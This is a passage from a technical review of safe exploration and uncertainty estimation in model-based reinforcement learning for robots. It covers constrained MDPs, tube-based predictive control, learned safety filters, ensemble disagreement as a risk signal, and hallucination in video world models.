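A *constrained Markov decision process* separates danger from reward. The agent maximises its return subject to a limit on its expected cost:

E[ Σ γ^t c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d,

where c is, for example, 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and d is the cost budget. A higher reward no longer justifies extra falls, but the limit still applies only to the average. With d = 0.01 and no discounting, the robot may fall once in 100 trips. Its chance of completing 1,000 trips without a fall is then about 1 in 23,000. Discounting loosens the limit further. At γ = 0.99, a fall at step 200 counts as only 0.13.

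A *state-wise constraint* requires every state in every run to stay within a permitted set. Since the agent does not know the dynamics, a proof can usually guarantee this only with probability at least 1 − α, but that probability covers the whole learning process rather than a single run. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, note that a policy trained with state-wise constraints also satisfies constraints that apply on average, but not necessarily the reverse. In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues consider average constraints insufficient in many settings, because exploration can damage the hardware or endanger its operators.

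### Planning with a tube

Safe model predictive control enforces state-wise constraints by predicting a set of possible states at each step instead of a single state. With a Gaussian process model, the error bound βu holds at all inputs at once with probability at least 1 − α. The controller applies this bound step by step from the current state to get a sequence of sets called a *tube*. If the bound holds, the real trajectory stays inside the tube for every plan the controller makes.

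A plan's whole tube must stay inside the permitted states, and its last cross-section must lie in a *terminal set*, a region where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely. If a later search finds no new plan, the robot can fall back on the old one and follow the rest of it into the terminal set.

Suppose the robot balances on a single wheel, so that it cannot simply stop, and has to cross a footbridge 1 metre wide. A known controller keeps it upright in the rooms at both ends. Only its sideways position matters, which must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line. If w_n is half the width of the tube after n moves, then

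w_{n+1} = K w_n + βu + b,

where K is the factor by which the dynamics stretch an existing deviation and b is the largest possible noise. Let u and b both be 0.01 metres. The half-width of the tube, in metres, is then:

| Moves | K = 1.1, β = 4 | K = 1.1, β = 2 | K = 0.8, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.22 |

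The crossing takes ten moves. With K = 1.1 and β = 4, the tube extends past the edge at the eighth move, so the controller never lets the robot cross. The tube has to allow for model errors that push the robot the same way at every move, but this may be far too cautious. If the errors were independent and spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05 metres, the robot's position after ten moves would have a standard deviation of 0.15 metres, and it would fall on fewer than one crossing in 1,000.

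With β = 2 the tube just fits, but the guarantee no longer covers the whole crossing, because this multiplier corresponds roughly to a 95% interval at one input. A better remedy is to plan with a feedback rule that steers the robot back towards the centre line. If the rule lowers K to 0.8, the tube never extends more than 0.25 metres on either side. The plan must then reserve some of the steering range for these corrections.

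More data would also narrow the tube by lowering u. A robot that never sets out across the bridge, however, collects no data there.

### Exploring within reach of safety

SageDynX, the algorithm by Prajapat and colleagues, avoids this deadlock by planning partial excursions. On the footbridge, three moves out and three moves back give a tube with a half-width of 0.39 metres, which fits, so the robot can explore the first part. If the new data lower u, it can go further next time.

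Each exploratory plan has to be safe under every model in the confidence set and has to lead to an uncertain place under at least one of them. The real robot may miss that place, because its dynamics differ from the model's. It learns something anyway. If the model were accurate to within ε along the real path, the real and the planned positions after h steps would differ by at most

(ε + b)(1 + L + … + L^(h−1)),

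where L limits how strongly the dynamics and the policy together stretch a deviation. A larger gap means that the robot passed through a place where the error exceeded ε, and it now has data from there. If the gap is small, the robot came close to the uncertain place it was aiming for.

The robot only needs a plan that would take it back. It doesn't have to go back after each excursion, and it can replan as soon as it has new data. It stops exploring when a lower bound on the return of its best safe plan comes close to the highest return that any plausible model allows. With probability at least 1 − α, the robot respects the constraints at every time step, without resets, and finds in finite time a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach by gradually extending the safe ones. It will not find a good policy that unsafe ones separate from these.

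The proof assumes bounded noise and the usual Gaussian process conditions, including a known limit on the norm of the true dynamics. The robot must also start in a safe set where a known controller works under every plausible model, where it can steer from any state to any other, and where its model is already accurate. A designer must supply most of this knowledge in advance. The guarantee on return covers only a finite horizon, and the analysis depends exponentially on that horizon if L is above 1.

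Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on a simulated racing car with four state variables and a simulated drone with six. Its regret was about a tenth of that of two other controllers, one that did not learn and one that explored before pursuing the task. Their implementation computes the tube fast enough by using a finite number of functions drawn from the Gaussian process. Planning one control sequence for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

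### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a cautious policy that came from a simulator or from recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent try a new action a in state s at step t only if

C_t + γ^t Q̄(s, a) < d.

C_t is the discounted cost so far, and Q̄ is an upper bound on the expected cost of taking the action and following the cautious policy afterwards. Suppose the budget is 5 and the agent has used 2 by step 50, with γ = 0.99. An action with Q̄ = 4 gives a total of 2 + 0.99^50 × 4 ≈ 4.4, so the agent may take it. If Q̄ were 6, the total would be about 5.6, which is over budget, so the cautious policy would take over.

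The new policy trains in the learned model. An imagined rollout ends when the cautious policy would take over, and the agent then receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid the takeover wherever it can earn more by itself. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to collect data that will make Q̄ less pessimistic.

SOOPER computes Q̄ by adding λu to the cost at every imagined step. This penalty is the counterpart of the bonus in SOMBRL, and the theoretical value of λ is again too large to be useful. With the values from the SOMBRL example, costs of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is about 12,800, so the agent could almost never try anything new.

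Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and the regret grows sublinearly. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every initially plausible model. The guarantee does not rule out a high-cost failure in a single run, and Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on individual states to future work.

In practice, SOOPER uses an ensemble of neural networks, and the proof applies only if the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are well calibrated everywhere. In experiments, SOOPER met its safety constraint on all five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. It was also tested on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing 60 actions per second. Across five runs, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's return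 and met the safety constraint throughout.

### Safety filters for neural networks

A *safety filter* checks a policy's actions without changing the learning algorithm. The policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for the closest action that still has a safe continuation. Filters that plan ahead with a tube have mostly relied on engineering models or Gaussian processes. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) extends these filters to probabilistic ensembles with a filter called UPSi.

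In one dimension, UPSi's rule for the tube reduces to

w_{n+1} = K w_n + c σ̄ + e_n,

where σ̄ is the noise estimate that Infoprop also uses, fused from all the networks, and c limits how many standard deviations the noise can reach. The term e_n covers the error from treating the dynamics as linear across the tube, and it grows with w_n.

This formula does not include disagreement among the networks. UPSi handles that with a separate constraint, which requires the whole tube to stay where noise makes up most of the predicted variance. Noise's share is the ratio σ̄²/(σ̄² + d²) from Infoprop, which is 0.98 on dry floor and ⅓ on the rug. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps the tube off the rug, much as it would keep it off a staircase.

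This share depends on the noise as well as the disagreement. If the networks disagreed as much about the wet square as they do about the rug, the wet square's share would be 0.89, and the filter would let the robot through. The noise would make the tube wide, but the tube would not allow for a wrong mean.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every possible trajectory if, within the trusted region, the ensemble is unbiased and does not underestimate the noise. The noise must also be bounded and the dynamics smooth, with known constants. If all the networks make the same error about the rug, the ensemble is biased and the filter allows the crossing.

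For a simulated cart balancing a pole, where the constants were known, the tube contained the trajectories from 100,000 simulations. The benchmark version of UPSi is simpler. It ignores the linearisation error, plans without a feedback rule, checks uncertainty only along the centre of the tube and may violate constraints, with a penalty, when it finds no safe plan. These changes void the guarantee, but on a pendulum, the cart and a drone with 12 state variables, this version still had fewer constraint violations than an earlier ensemble filter that did not limit model uncertainty. Its returns were similar to those of MBPO without a filter. Solving the planning problem is still slow, and Frauenknecht and colleagues have yet to test the filter on hardware.

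### Learning the filter

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a second policy to act as the filter. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only some initial data and a definition of failure. For a robot whose only control is steering, from −1 to 1, the filter might set a lower limit of 0.2. It would then leave a proposed action of 0.6 unchanged and raise −0.3 to 0.2. With several controls, the limit becomes a flat boundary through the space of actions.

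The filter trains entirely on long Infoprop rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the robot is safe and the model's uncertainty is below a threshold. If the robot fails or enters a poorly modelled region, the filter receives −1/(1 − γ) and the rollout ends. A small penalty discourages limits that are stricter than necessary. The control policy then explores the real environment with the filter in place, and the new data enlarge the trusted region for the next round.

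The filter's value estimate also indicates how long the robot should stay safe. At γ = 0.99, a value of 90 out of 100 corresponds to an expected time to failure of at least 298 steps. The expected time is an average under the model, and the bound relies on the learned value being correct.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a version of the cart-pole task in which the cart has to move to a distant goal, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six controls. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods, including one that limits average cost. On the cart-pole task, it failed at most once in each of ten training runs, not counting failures while collecting the initial data.

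The filter reduced the return, and Infoprop without a filter scored consistently higher than all the safe methods. On the walker task, the trusted region grew less than on the cart-pole task and performance stagnated, so the filter probably kept the robot from exploring enough.

Dyna-SAuR does not strictly guarantee safety, as Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge in their overview. It learns from sampled rollouts, so it can miss dangerous action sequences that the samples did not include. Its safety also carries over to the real robot only to the extent that the model is accurate where its uncertainty is low.

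### The Mini Wheelbot

*Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026) shows that a model of this kind can be accurate enough for the Mini Wheelbot, a real robot that falls over easily. The policy sets the motor torques directly and has to drive the robot around a fixed track as fast as possible. The onboard sensors provide only an estimate of the robot's state.

A person first collected data by driving the robot with a joystick while an approximate model predictive controller handled the motors. The robot then repeatedly drove with its current policy and sent the data to a computing cluster, which retrained the ensemble and improved the policy on Infoprop rollouts. Because the cluster ran many simulations in parallel, training took about as long as collecting the data. Trained this way, the policy beat the nonlinear model predictive controller after 11 minutes of real driving.

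This result is about speed and data efficiency, not how well a filter prevents failures. It does support using uncertainty to decide where a simulation is reliable, which any learned filter depends on.

### Unpredictable is not the same as dangerous

UPSi and Dyna-SAuR combine uncertainty with a definition of failure. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested uncertainty as the only danger signal. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. It had a 32-beam range sensor but could not observe how the obstacles were moving.

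The planner compared 50 action sequences of ten steps each. It minimised the predicted distance to the goal, plus a small cost for large actions and λ times a risk signal. Without the risk signal, nothing in this objective discouraged collisions. Wang kept the model and the planner fixed and compared four signals over 200 episodes each. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in a collision:

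| Weight λ | Ensemble disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement made collisions more frequent. The learned predictor nearly halved them. It is a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded state-action pairs, each labelled by whether the next step ended in a collision. The two signals in the last columns, which come from the sensor's view of the obstacles, reduced collisions even more.

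Ensemble disagreement can fail as a safety signal because it measures uncertainty about an outcome, not the danger of that outcome. If every network in a robot's ensemble correctly predicts that driving forward leads into a wall, their disagreement is zero at the most dangerous spot in the room. Disagreement can be high in an empty, harmless corner that the robot has never visited. If a penalty on disagreement is the only risk signal, the robot avoids the corner and drives closer to the wall.

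Wang's measurements fit this explanation. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, whose motion the model predicted well once the sensor had detected them. Disagreement was highest in open areas, where the model had little data. A state that led to a collision had higher disagreement than a harmless state only 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for the learned predictor was 97%.

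A more accurate model did not help much either. When Wang trained one of the models on 400 episodes instead of 25, its prediction error over ten steps fell by a factor of 3.4, but the collision rate only dropped from 16% to 14%.

The rise from 26% to 34% is less certain than the predictor's benefit, and Wang reports no significance test for the rise. If the sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for the drop from 26% to 14%. The episodes used the same starting positions and obstacles, so a paired test could give a clearer answer about the rise.

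The study also covers only one small simulated arena and an ensemble of three networks. Wang restricts the conclusion to settings where the agent cannot observe everything relevant and where a small change in position can turn a safe step into a collision. Wang says uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in fully observed environments with smooth dynamics. The experiment also does not contradict the results for UPSi and Dyna-SAuR. Both filters count a collision as a failure, so they would reject a plan that leads into a wall no matter how low the model's uncertainty is.

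Wang recommends measuring how well a risk signal predicts actual failures before adding it to a planner, and rejecting signals that do little better than chance. Both this check and training a collision predictor require recorded failures. A simulator can produce them without damage, but a real robot beside a staircase cannot safely collect them by falling. For that robot, a sensor that measures the distance to the edge is a more practical signal.

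## How are uncertainty estimates tested, and where do they fail?

Wang's collision study showed that a plausible uncertainty estimate can mislead a planner. Researchers test estimates by counting how often stated intervals contain the outcome, comparing the estimate with the model's error one step ahead, repeating this comparison over whole rollouts, or removing the estimate from the algorithm to see whether the return falls.

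### Size and order

The most direct test uses held-out transitions, where 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes. Benechehab and colleagues checked all confidence levels at once. For each recorded outcome, they computed the probability the model had assigned to lower values. If a model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their ensemble's probabilities clustered around 0.5, which means the outcomes fell near the middle of intervals that were too wide.

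Intervals of random width can pass this test, so it does not show whether the uncertainty estimate is larger where the model is worse. Researchers check this with the *rank correlation* (Spearman's ρ) between the estimate and the true error, which is 1 if ranking the predictions by either one gives the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Another measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen bad prediction has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen good one, which is 0.5 if the estimates are guesses.

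An estimate can pass one test perfectly and fail the other:

| Surface | True error | Estimate A | Estimate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 1 cm | 0.01 cm | 60 cm |
| Wet square | 4 cm | 0.04 cm | 60 cm |
| Rug | 100 cm | 1 cm | 60 cm |

Estimate A ranks the errors perfectly, but an interval extending twice the estimate on either side of the prediction never contains the outcome. An interval built the same way from estimate B always contains the outcome, but B is the same on the rug as on dry floor. A method that ends rollouts when the estimate exceeds a threshold needs only the correct ranking, so it could use A with a threshold of 0.5 cm. But a safety tube built from A with β = 2 would be 50 times too narrow.

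### Errors over a whole rollout

Researchers test an uncertainty estimate on states the model itself has predicted by running the same actions in a simulator. They can set the simulator to each imagined state and measure the *step error*, the error of the next prediction alone. Or they can let the simulator run from the start and measure the *accumulated error*, the distance between the imagined and real trajectories.

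Suppose the model predicts that the robot crosses the rug, but the real robot gets stuck there. Two moves later, the imagined robot is on bare floor, where the step error and the networks' disagreement are both small, but the accumulated error is about two metres and still growing. Disagreement at a single step can therefore track the step error well without measuring the error accumulated over the rollout.

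Error and disagreement both tend to grow along a rollout, so they correlate even if disagreement contains no information beyond the step number. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, pooled all the steps of their rollouts and found that the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. A fair test compares error and disagreement across predictions at the same step.

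Comparing returns with and without the uncertainty term shows whether the term improves the outcome users care about, but not why. If Sims and colleagues are right that penalties help on D4RL mainly by lowering untrained values at the ends of rollouts, a higher return is not evidence that the penalty tracks model error.

### Lu and colleagues' comparison

When Lu and colleagues compared six penalty measures in 2021, each offline algorithm had its own measure, and there was little evidence for choosing between them. In one experiment, they trained ensembles on a D4RL dataset and tested them on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. In another, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and picked those whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed the imagined steps of these policies in the simulator to measure the step errors. The table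 gives rank correlations with the true error:

| Measure | HalfCheetah, other data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise difference of means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Square root of total variance | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
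| Total variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first four measures performed similarly, though the square root of the total variance did slightly better. On HalfCheetah, all four were clearly worse when a policy exploited the model, which is when a penalty matters most. The simulated robots move without noise, so the comparison could not show the weakness of measures that include predicted noise.

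Step error rose in spikes along a rollout rather than growing steadily, and the model often returned to accurate predictions afterward. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested how well the uncertainty measures detect extreme cases. The square root of the total variance had an AUC of 0.90 for detecting the worst 10% of step errors, but only 0.79 for detecting the 10% of imagined states farthest from the data. Because this measure detects model error better than distance from the data, a penalty based on it allows a policy to go beyond the data where the model still predicts well.

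When large errors are rare, an uncertainty estimate can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms. For the worst 1% of step errors, the AUC rose to 0.93, but the average precision was only 0.25. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds. A method that discards every flagged transition would therefore also discard many good ones.

### Ensemble size, weight and horizon

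Lu and colleagues found that no single ensemble size was best in every setting. Adding networks improved the correlation between estimated uncertainty and true error in some settings and worsened it in others, depending on the robot, the data and the uncertainty measure. Measures that take a maximum also changed in scale as the ensemble grew, while the total variance stayed fairly stable.

They then searched for the best combination of measure, weight, horizon and ensemble size for each of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. They selected a measure based on total variance for nine datasets and MOPO's measure for the other three. The selected ensembles had 6 to 13 networks, and the weights ranged from 0.2 to 39, though weights for different measures are not directly comparable. The horizon was at least 12 steps on nine datasets, where MOPO had used one or five. The average score rose from 34.2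 in their own run of MOPO to 65.2 with the selected settings.

A single configuration, with 20-step rollouts, the square root of the total variance and an automatically adjusted weight, averaged 49.0 across all datasets. Nearly half of the improvement therefore did not require separate settings for each dataset.

Ranking tests can miss differences that affect the policy. Total variance and its square root rank predictions in almost the same order, but using the variance as the penalty never gave a high return on Hopper, while it brought large gains on HalfCheetah. Squaring makes large penalties larger relative to small ones, which changes the policy even when the ranking stays the same.

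Later work supports some of these findings. NEUBAY also did better with long rollouts and more networks, and MACURA failed on the humanoid with one of the two weakest measures.

Benechehab and colleagues compared an ensemble with two kinds of single model on Hopper. Return depended more on one-step calibration and likelihood than on accuracy over many steps. They suggest this is because the agent learned values from single steps. On the medium dataset, ranking the models by either one-step measure gave the same order as ranking them by return. With three kinds of model, such a match would occur by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence.

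### Why a higher return can mislead

In most of these comparisons, the researchers used the true environment to choose settings, which can bias the reported scores upward. In the runs by Lu and colleagues, MOPO's score on Hopper's medium-replay data had a standard deviation of 27.8 across four seeds, so a four-seed average has a standard error of about 14. If four combinations of weight and horizon were equally good and equally noisy, the highest of their four-seed averages would exceed the true score by about 14 points in expectation. This is the optimizer's curse again, affecting the researcher instead of the agent. Scoring the chosen setting on new runs would remove the bias.

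Selecting among agents from the same run has a similar effect. Benechehab and colleagues kept the agent with the highest real return during a million training steps. They argue that this is fair for comparing models because they treated all models alike. But picking the best agent raises the score more for a method whose return fluctuates more.

All these comparisons are uncertain because they use few seeds. With three seeds, the autoregressive model's 90% confidence interval on medium-replay data was 70.6 ± 19.9. Benechehab and colleagues say that some of the differences between their other models depended on "a couple of lucky seeds".

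The scores may also come from different data. MOReL averaged 64.4 in its original paper, close to Lu and colleagues' 65.2, but MOReL used a later version of D4RL whose recorded behaviour was better. According to Benechehab and colleagues, MOReL's agent also received the robot's forward velocity, which the benchmark normally hides. Most of the evidence comes from three simulated robots whose state the agent can observe exactly, whereas a robot with a camera has to infer its state from images.

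### The recurrent state-space model

Many image-based agents, including several versions of Dreamer, use a *recurrent state-space model* (RSSM). At each step, it combines a memory h with a random vector z. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, write the model behind DreamerV3 as

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), with z_t drawn from q(z_t | h_t, x_t) or p(z_t | h_t),

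where x_t is the camera image. While the robot is driving, the *posterior* q uses each new image to correct the state. During a rollout there are no images, so the model draws z_t from the *prior* p, which depends only on the memory. Further networks predict the reward and reconstruct the image from h_t and z_t.

For each recorded step, training maximises

log p(x_t | h_t, z_t) + log p(r_t | h_t, z_t) − KL(q ‖ p).

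The first two terms train the model to reconstruct the image and the reward accurately. The third, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between posterior and prior, trains the prior to predict the state that the posterior will infer once it receives the recorded image.

Researchers estimate epistemic uncertainty by measuring the disagreement among small networks that predict the next latent state or the encoded next image, as in Plan2Explore. The predictions are vectors with no direct physical meaning.

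### "Biased Dreams"

MACURA relied on the assumption that networks with enough capacity are accurate wherever they agree. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar reasoning holds for the RSSM on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged cheetah run, hopping on one leg, and making a two-legged walker run. For each task, they trained five agents with different random seeds on a million steps, along with five-member ensembles. They tested both the original RSSM and the version used in later Dreamer agents, in which z consists of discrete variables.

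In each agent's rollouts, the ten states with the lowest disagreement counted as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. Ten new 50-step rollouts started from each. An additional network translated the latent states into body positions. The difference between these positions and the simulator's positions after the same actions measures accumulated error.

When the model predicted without images, its error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low and steady from familiar states. From unfamiliar states, it started high but soon fell to the same level while the error kept growing. When the model received real images and predicted only one step ahead, it stayed accurate from familiar states, and its initially large error from unfamiliar states fell.

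Imagined rollouts without images also systematically overestimated the reward, whereas predictions from states updated with real images were accurate. Berger and colleagues found this by comparing each predicted reward with the one the simulator gave for the same actions, using 1,000 random starting states per agent. An agent that learns from these overestimates may come to prefer behaviour that earns less actual reward.

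Berger and colleagues propose that the RSSM has an *attractor*, which draws rollouts towards latent states that resemble the training data. In the rug example, the model was trained only on images of bare floor, so its prior was never trained to produce a robot tangled in fringe. It may instead produce a familiar state in which the robot keeps rolling. The networks' predictions then agree, and the imagined robot reaches the dock. Since a trained agent's recent data contain many successful steps, the most familiar states may also have high rewards.

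One way to look for an attractor is to project the latent states onto two dimensions and draw the typical direction of movement at each point. In one such plot, a rollout from an unfamiliar state soon joined the main flow. In a similar plot for an ensemble that predicts physical states, a rollout that also started from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and its uncertainty stayed high.

They caution that these plots are "observations rather than definitive findings". The plots show only the best training run for each task, and the comparison with the physical-state ensemble uses a different version of the cheetah. There is still no formal account of the attractor. They suspect that the attractor comes from how such models learn their latent states. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone would not remove it.

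Selection may also explain some of the fall in disagreement, because states chosen for their extreme disagreement tend to lead to less extreme ones even without an attractor. But it cannot explain why, when predictions started from familiar states, disagreement stayed flat while the error grew.

Berger and colleagues report disagreement separately for each step. A running total, like the one Infoprop uses for physical states, would retain the high values from the start of an unfamiliar rollout. It would help less when a rollout starts in a familiar state and drifts away from reality without the disagreement rising.

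### Why latent disagreement can still help

Other agents have benefited from the same kind of signal. Liu and colleagues added an ensemble to DreamerV3 and used its disagreement as an exploration bonus and as a filter for imagined rollouts. The filter keeps a running mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the disagreement at each imagined step t. It flags a state if

u(s_t, a_t) > μ_t + βσ_t

and discards the rollout if the share of flagged states reaches a set limit.

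In a driving simulator, after 100,000 training steps, this agent earned a reward of 476, compared with 413 for the next-best method and 375 for plain DreamerV3. It drove 502 metres per episode, compared with DreamerV3's 391. Its total crash intensity was also higher, at 3,064 against 2,449, but about the same per metre. Liu and colleagues also report improvements on three other benchmarks. In two of these, they chose tasks on which DreamerV3 had done poorly, so the average gain on a full benchmark might be smaller.

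These gains are consistent with "Biased Dreams". Berger and colleagues found that disagreement is high when a rollout first enters unfamiliar territory, which can be enough for an exploration bonus to work. It is less clear that the filter works as intended. If disagreement is high for only a few steps before the rollout settles into familiar states, the share of flagged states may stay below the limit, and the filter would then keep the kind of rollout that Berger and colleagues warn about. A higher return does not show whether the discarded rollouts were less accurate than those kept.

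Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, directly measured the accuracy of uncertainty estimates in models that do not use an RSSM. Five predictors shared a frozen, pretrained image encoder. The rank correlation between their disagreement and their error in predicting latent vectors was 0.68 when actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.03 when actions were random. In two other families of latent models, the correlations were 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Including distance from the training data in the estimate slightly lowered both figures, to 0.76 and 0.39.

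A small error in the latent vector does not guarantee a small physical error. On a running task, Vakalis tested how well three LeWorldModel checkpoints predicted the effect of different actions on the robot's speed. The predicted change in the latent vector pointed in roughly the right direction overall, but the part that encodes speed was almost at right angles to the real change and about twice as large. The speed predictions were therefore worse than assuming the actions had no effect.

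### A floor that turns slippery

Khan and Šiljak compared disagreement among three predictors with physical error. They used DINO-WM on PushT, a block-pushing task, and the predictors shared a fixed image encoder. A small extra network read the block's position from each latent vector. For one-step predictions under familiar conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and position error was 0.56. By step 15 of a rollout, it had fallen to 0.22.

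They then changed the environment during a run and let the predictors see the last three real images before each one-step prediction. The table shows how much each quantity differed from its value in an identical run without the change. "Surprise" is the difference in latent space between the prediction and the image that then arrived.

| Change | Physical error | Surprise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
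| Slippery floor, so that the block keeps sliding | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, at the step it happens | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

On the slippery floor, the physical error almost tripled while disagreement fell by about a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting, which has no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change in the experiment did.

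The predictors did not use the evidence that the floor had changed. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current image and the action almost determine the next image. Predicting that image therefore required little knowledge of how fast the block was sliding. Khan and Šiljak removed all motion from the input by replacing the three images with three copies of the latest one. The error on the slippery floor hardly changed, either for their predictors or for the original DINO-WM predictor.

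A more varied ensemble would probably not solve this problem, because networks that all ignore the block's motion will not disagree about it. Training with varied friction might, but the next change could affect something else that was constant in the training data. Surprise did respond to the physical changes, but an agent can measure surprise only after acting.

The study covers one task and three networks, each trained about 5% as much as the original predictor. Reading positions from latent vectors also introduced an error of 4.8 pixels, compared with a typical error of 7.9 pixels in the block's position. Correcting for this slightly increased the estimated effect of the slippery floor.

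The attractor did not reappear in this experiment. Over 50 imagined steps, disagreement kept growing roughly in line with the step number, although it ranked the errors poorly. Vakalis found that predictions moved towards the training data, but did not establish the full pattern that would indicate an attractor. The evidence for the attractor so far comes from the RSSM.

### Large video models

Some newer world models generate video of the predicted results of a robot's actions. Errors that look plausible but depart from what would really happen are often called *hallucinations*. As with the RSSM, they can make a policy look too good. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated and simulated outcomes for four robot policies on two-armed tasks. In a line fitted to the baseline model's results, a true success rate of 10% corresponds to a predicted rate of about 18%, because the model showed failed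 grasps as successful. Further training reduced the average error in the predicted success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

Ensembles are usually too expensive here, because a single video model may have billions of parameters. Researchers have looked for signals that need only one model. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a relatively small model, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals:

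- how much a predicted latent vector changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again;
- how much the prediction still moves in the later passes of the generation process, which refines it step by step;
- how much the predictions vary when the model starts from different random noise.

All three signals also rose with the amount of movement in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the usual amount of movement. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal tracked the true rollout error. Errors were concentrated where the training data were sparse, and the signals could guide new data collection. With 50 real trajectories, the model adapted to unseen tasks.

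The third signal does not separate ignorance from chance, because even a perfect model of the wet square would give different predictions for different random noise. The accuracy test also used the training tasks, so it does not show how well the signals rank errors when the environment changes.

*How Confident are Video Models?* (2025) introduced a method that gives one uncertainty value for a whole video and splits it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. But a robot may need to know which part of the scene is unreliable, and when. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a small network to predict, for each part of each latent frame, the probability that the video model's error is below a chosen threshold.

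On held-out robot videos, these probabilities were well calibrated on average but less good at distinguishing accurate parts from inaccurate ones. The correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with a fixed threshold and −0.17 for one with an adjustable threshold, where a perfect linear relationship would give −1. In a third version, confidence rose with error, but not after the researchers excluded large errors, which were rare in the training data.

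Other methods act on such signals. *HaWMPO* (2026) trains a network to score hallucination in each eight-frame chunk of video and uses the score to adjust the reward in imagined rollouts, much as MOPO does. *SC3-Eval* (2026) uses a video model to evaluate robot policies and ends a rollout early when the model's uncertainty is high, an approach similar to MOReL's.

Mei and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, recording 50 trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. In the examples they show, the confidence maps marked the hallucinated regions. But the calibration guarantee applies only to data like the training data. Most of the changes also affected the robot's surroundings or appearance, and the attachments were too light to noticeably alter its movement. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the method would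 detect a slippery floor that looks the same as before.
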